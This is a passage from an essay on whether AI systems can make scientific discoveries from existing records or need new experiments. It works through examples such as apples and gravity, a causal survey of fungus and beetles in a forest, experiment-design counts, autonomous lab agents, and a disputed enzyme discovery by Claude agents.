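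Newton's theory also implies that apples attract each other, which a webcam can't detect. Two apples of 100 grams each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each one by roughly a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of that, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Measuring the attraction between objects in a laboratory takes a deliberate experiment that nobody would film by accident. When Henry Cavendish did it in 1798, he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate twisting balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

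The video also fits many other theories. The camera could be on a spaceship that is speeding up, or the ground could pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple, so a reasoner who prefers simple theories has reason to rank it low.

titotal finally reveals that the essay's own pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, and that neither program included Newton's gravity or Einstein's. A superintelligence that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about where they came from.

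Defenders of Yudkowsky point out that he only said general relativity would be one of the hypotheses. They add that an inverse-square force is a natural guess in three dimensions, and that general relativity might look as simple as Newton's theory to a mind fluent in the mathematics of curved space. The spaceship even helps their case, since Einstein started from the idea that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. So a superintelligence might well think of the theory. But over a fall of one metre, Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ by about a nanometre at most, so thinking about the video could not show which was right.

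Yudkowsky's story supports this distinction between thinking of a theory and confirming it. After ten years of work, a planet full of geniuses still had two possible theories. The first 128 bits of the second grid, about two minutes of new data, were enough to eliminate one.

### When a million observations are not enough

More data of the same kind doesn't always help. Suppose a forester finds a fungus in half the trees in a forest, and beetles in half. The two match in 80 percent of the trees, meaning that a tree has both or neither:

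| | Beetles | No beetles |
|---|---|---|
| Fungus | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| No fungus | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The fungus might attract beetles, with half the trees catching the fungus by chance and beetles then settling in 80 percent of the infected trees and 20 percent of the others. Or the beetles might carry the fungus, with half the trees getting beetles by chance and the fungus then infecting 80 percent of those trees and 20 percent of the others. Both explanations give exactly this table, so any survey result is equally probable under either. If the forester thought them equally likely before surveying a million trees, she should still think so afterwards.

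An intervention separates them. Write X = 1 if a tree has the fungus, Y = 1 if it has beetles, and do(X = 1) if the forester infects the tree herself. Then

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.8 if X causes Y, and 0.5 if Y causes X.

If beetles carry the fungus, infecting a tree by hand does nothing to attract them, and they turn up half the time as before. A drought could also explain the survey by weakening trees and so letting in both. For this to produce the same table, the fungus and the beetles would each have to match the drought damage in about 89 percent of trees. Two kinds of experiment tell all three explanations apart:

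| Explanation | Beetles after adding fungus | Fungus after adding beetles |
|---|---|---|
| Fungus attracts beetles | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Beetles carry fungus | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Drought lets in both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose she infects 20 trees at random and beetles settle in 16 of them. Each tree with beetles multiplies the odds that the fungus attracts them by 0.8/0.5, and each tree without multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.5. The combined odds are 1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 47 to 1, over either of the other explanations.

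Observation can sometimes reveal the direction of a cause. If the fungus always appears weeks before the beetles, the beetles probably didn't bring it. A third variable can also help. Suppose drought and lightning are unrelated, but both kill trees. Among dead trees, those without lightning scars will be more likely to have suffered from drought. From that pattern, the forester can tell without an experiment that the tree's death is the common effect. The survey of fungus and beetles happens to contain no such clue.

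### How many experiments it takes

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) calculates how many experiments it takes to determine which of N variables cause which others. In each experiment, researchers set some variables at random and see which of the others respond. If they can set only one variable per experiment, N − 1 experiments are always enough and sometimes necessary. If they can set any number at once, they need only about log₂ N + 1.

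Researchers can achieve the lower number by giving every variable a different binary code. With 64 variables, each code has six digits. In the first experiment, the researchers set every variable whose first digit is 1, in the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two codes differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, at least one experiment sets one and leaves the other free. The researchers then observe the variables in a seventh round, without setting any, to learn which pairs are directly connected.

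| Variables | One set per experiment | Up to 16 set per experiment | Any number set per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 11 | 7 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 191 | 11 |

An "experiment" here is large enough to leave no doubt about which variables vary together, so each one could involve thousands of trees or cells. Eberhardt and colleagues also assume that no hidden factor affects two of the variables, that how researchers select their sample doesn't distort the results, and that causes never run in a circle, although they constantly do in living cells.

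Still, the table shows that reasoning can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. A good design cuts it from 1,023 to 11 without any new fact about the world. A clever AI system might find equally large reductions in real laboratories, but in the worst case at least one experiment is always necessary.

### What existing records can still yield

A model that reads a report of the forester's experiment learns what she learned. The survey was limited to passive observation, but a model trained only on records is not, because the scientific literature reports a vast number of past interventions, including clinical trials. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined over about five decades. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the clearest AI breakthroughs in science have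 tended to come in fields with plenty of organised data, such as structural biology, rather than in fields with the most sophisticated mathematical models.

Records can also contain discoveries that nobody has noticed. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson connected two sets of medical papers. Some reported that fish oil made blood less viscous, and others reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go cold and numb when blood vessels contract. He proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial published in 1989 found that it helped some patients. A new idea therefore doesn't always need a new observation, but it took a trial to find out whether Swanson's idea worked.

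*The Einstein Test*, a proposal by Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), would measure how much an AI system can discover from existing records. It resembles Hassabis's idea of training a model on what people knew in 1911, except that a committee of experts would choose which past breakthrough the system has to make. If the system made it, the observations it required must already have been on record, but those required for the next breakthrough might not be. The result would also depend heavily on the committee's choice, since some discoveries took years of thought about old data while others came straight after a new measurement.

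Simulations can replace some tests when scientists already know the relevant laws. Engineers, for example, crash thousands of simulated cars for every real one. But a simulated forest will only reproduce whichever direction of cause its programmer built in, and the chemistry models that learned from approximate calculations may have learned the errors along with the chemistry. A simulation can reveal unexpected consequences of its rules, but someone still has to check those rules against the world.

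### Agents that run their own experiments

Even if new observations are necessary, people may not have to make them. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers on how machines learn by trial and error, argued in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, that AI systems are approaching the limit of what they can learn from human data. They agree with empiricists that observation is necessary, but they expect AI agents to do it, learning mostly by acting in the world and measuring what happens. They point out that an agent that only imitated human reasoning would inherit people's mistakes. If it were trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago, it might explain nature by spirits, and it would need to make predictions and test them to do better.

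Machines have run experiments for years. In 2009 Ross King and colleagues reported that a robot called Adam had formed hypotheses about which yeast genes produce certain enzymes and run the laboratory experiments to test them. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues note in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that more recent AI agents have planned and carried out chemical syntheses.

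Some critics of the convergence hypotheses doubt that agents can keep forming hypotheses, testing them and revising them in light of the results. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes a test of this ability. ARIA's system, Albert, uses separate agents to explore, propose theories, direct the project, operate the simulated instruments and keep a compressed memory of what has happened. ARIA put Albert into five virtual worlds, including one of chemistry and one of genetics. Their hidden laws differ from those on Earth, so Albert could not succeed just by recalling textbook knowledge.

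Success rose sharply with models released in the six months before June 2026, though it varied a lot between models and between worlds. More elaborate software around the models brought almost no automatic benefit, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the models themselves. The critics' claim is out of date as a general statement about what agents can do in late 2026.

It may still hold for long projects in real laboratories. Virtual instruments don't leak or drift out of calibration, and the designers of a virtual world have already decided which quantities matter and made sure there is a law to find.

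In 2023 the team behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and argued that none of the 41 was new. They thought the automated analysis had mostly mistaken known compounds for its targets. If they are right, the robots made real observations but the software misinterpreted them, and running the robots for another year would have produced more of the same mistakes.

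#### Do experts have to judge the results?

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give a reason to think that people remain necessary. They argue that new science takes shape mainly in conversations within small groups of experts, and that models don't have access to these conversations. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper claiming that the standard detectors could not work. One of them praised its clear text, equations and figures, but they all decided to ignore it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the style was subtly wrong, and they considered that kind of attack on relativity long outdated.

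This account explains well how scientists avoid wasting time, but much of what it describes doesn't depend on conversation. A model can look up an author's record, or notice that a journal's contributors mostly cite one another. Companies could also let agents read laboratory messages and listen to meetings, and Collins and Thorne acknowledge that the barrier may be temporary. They also make an exception for what they call hypernormal science, where researchers agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving many set puzzles. Their example is molecular biology, and they see no reason why machines shouldn't contribute there.

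Collins and Thorne are less convincing about reasoning. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a simplified version of a famous probability puzzle, and later models solved it. They attribute the improvement to changes in what people had written, or to corrections by hand, rather than to better reasoning. That could be true of one puzzle, but it can't explain OpenAI's November 2026 proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, since many researchers had expected the answer to be 2.

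For now, scientists share the work of research with AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics for OpenAI in *Science at the Frontier*. The academics often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate when they were looking for a direction, but when they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked for improvements. On average, they came back to query, check or revise about a third of the answers.

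### An enzyme with no known function

The best recent test of what AI can discover in existing records comes from molecular biology. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that agents running its Claude models had found a previously unknown enzyme system in public DNA databases. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours, according to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, CNN, 2026).

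The agents were looking at reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Conventional programs search for features specified in advance, so they can miss anomalies that nobody expected. Yoon and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to know whether language models would notice one. The search covered 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that it produced 3,500 candidate systems, which the agents narrowed to 20 for further study.

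One of the 20 came from very large viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for the enzyme was next to a partner gene and a row of similar DNA segments, each about 200 letters long. According to the session records, Claude noticed the repeats by reading the DNA directly. During infections of *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these segments are highly active and appear as separate units, so Yoon and colleagues suspect the enzyme works with a set of different RNAs.

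How much of this Claude did alone is in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Hunt reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them, according to a New York Times story published in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If Mestre is right about the overlap, it also slightly weakens Collins and Thorne's argument, because it shows that experts now hold some of their private discussions with the models.

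The enzyme system was already in the databases, so finding it required no new samples. But Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) still described its function as unknown in early October. The company has built a laboratory to test hypotheses about such questions.

Biologists came to understand CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, in a similar way. Researchers in Japan noticed its strange repeats in 1987. In 2005 several groups compared the DNA between the repeats with existing databases and found that some of it matched viruses, which suggested an immune system. Two years later Rodolphe Barrangou, Philippe Horvath and colleagues inserted viral segments into bacteria, which became resistant to the matching virus. When they removed the segments, the resistance disappeared. Researchers had drawn a very good hypothesis from existing records, and then,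 as with the forester's trees, established the cause by intervening.

### Where hypotheses pile up

If AI makes hypotheses quick to produce but tests stay slow, untested hypotheses should accumulate. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in a survey of 637 British and American scientists by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they spent most of that time on more research. About 41 percent reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25 percent reported a shrinking one. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards physical experiments and validation.

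These are scientists' own estimates. A longer backlog could mean that laboratories lack the capacity to test good ideas, or that AI is producing weak ideas that don't deserve a test. The scientists reported spending a lot of time checking AI output, which fits the second possibility. They also reported a shift towards safer questions, which could leave unconceived alternatives unexplored even if laboratories tested more hypotheses than ever.

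Most of AI's discoveries have also been in areas where results can be checked quickly, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. It says that every month AI solves several of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, whereas results in the life sciences take longer and cost more to verify.

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman calculates that if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5 percent of a project's time, making them a hundred times faster shortens the whole project by less than 5 percent.

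But this assumes the team runs the same tests as before. If AI's hypotheses were also twice as likely to be right, and the team needed only half as many tests, the project would take about 48 weeks. Better-designed experiments could save even more time, judging by Eberhardt and colleagues' numbers. So AI could speed up science a great deal by improving the choice of what to test, without replacing any kind of experiment.

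The other way to go faster is to speed up the tests. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco startup that says its laboratory can go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the platform's six parts is AI, and it designs the drugs. The other five are computing infrastructure, rapid chemical synthesis, quality control, tests on cells and tests on mice.
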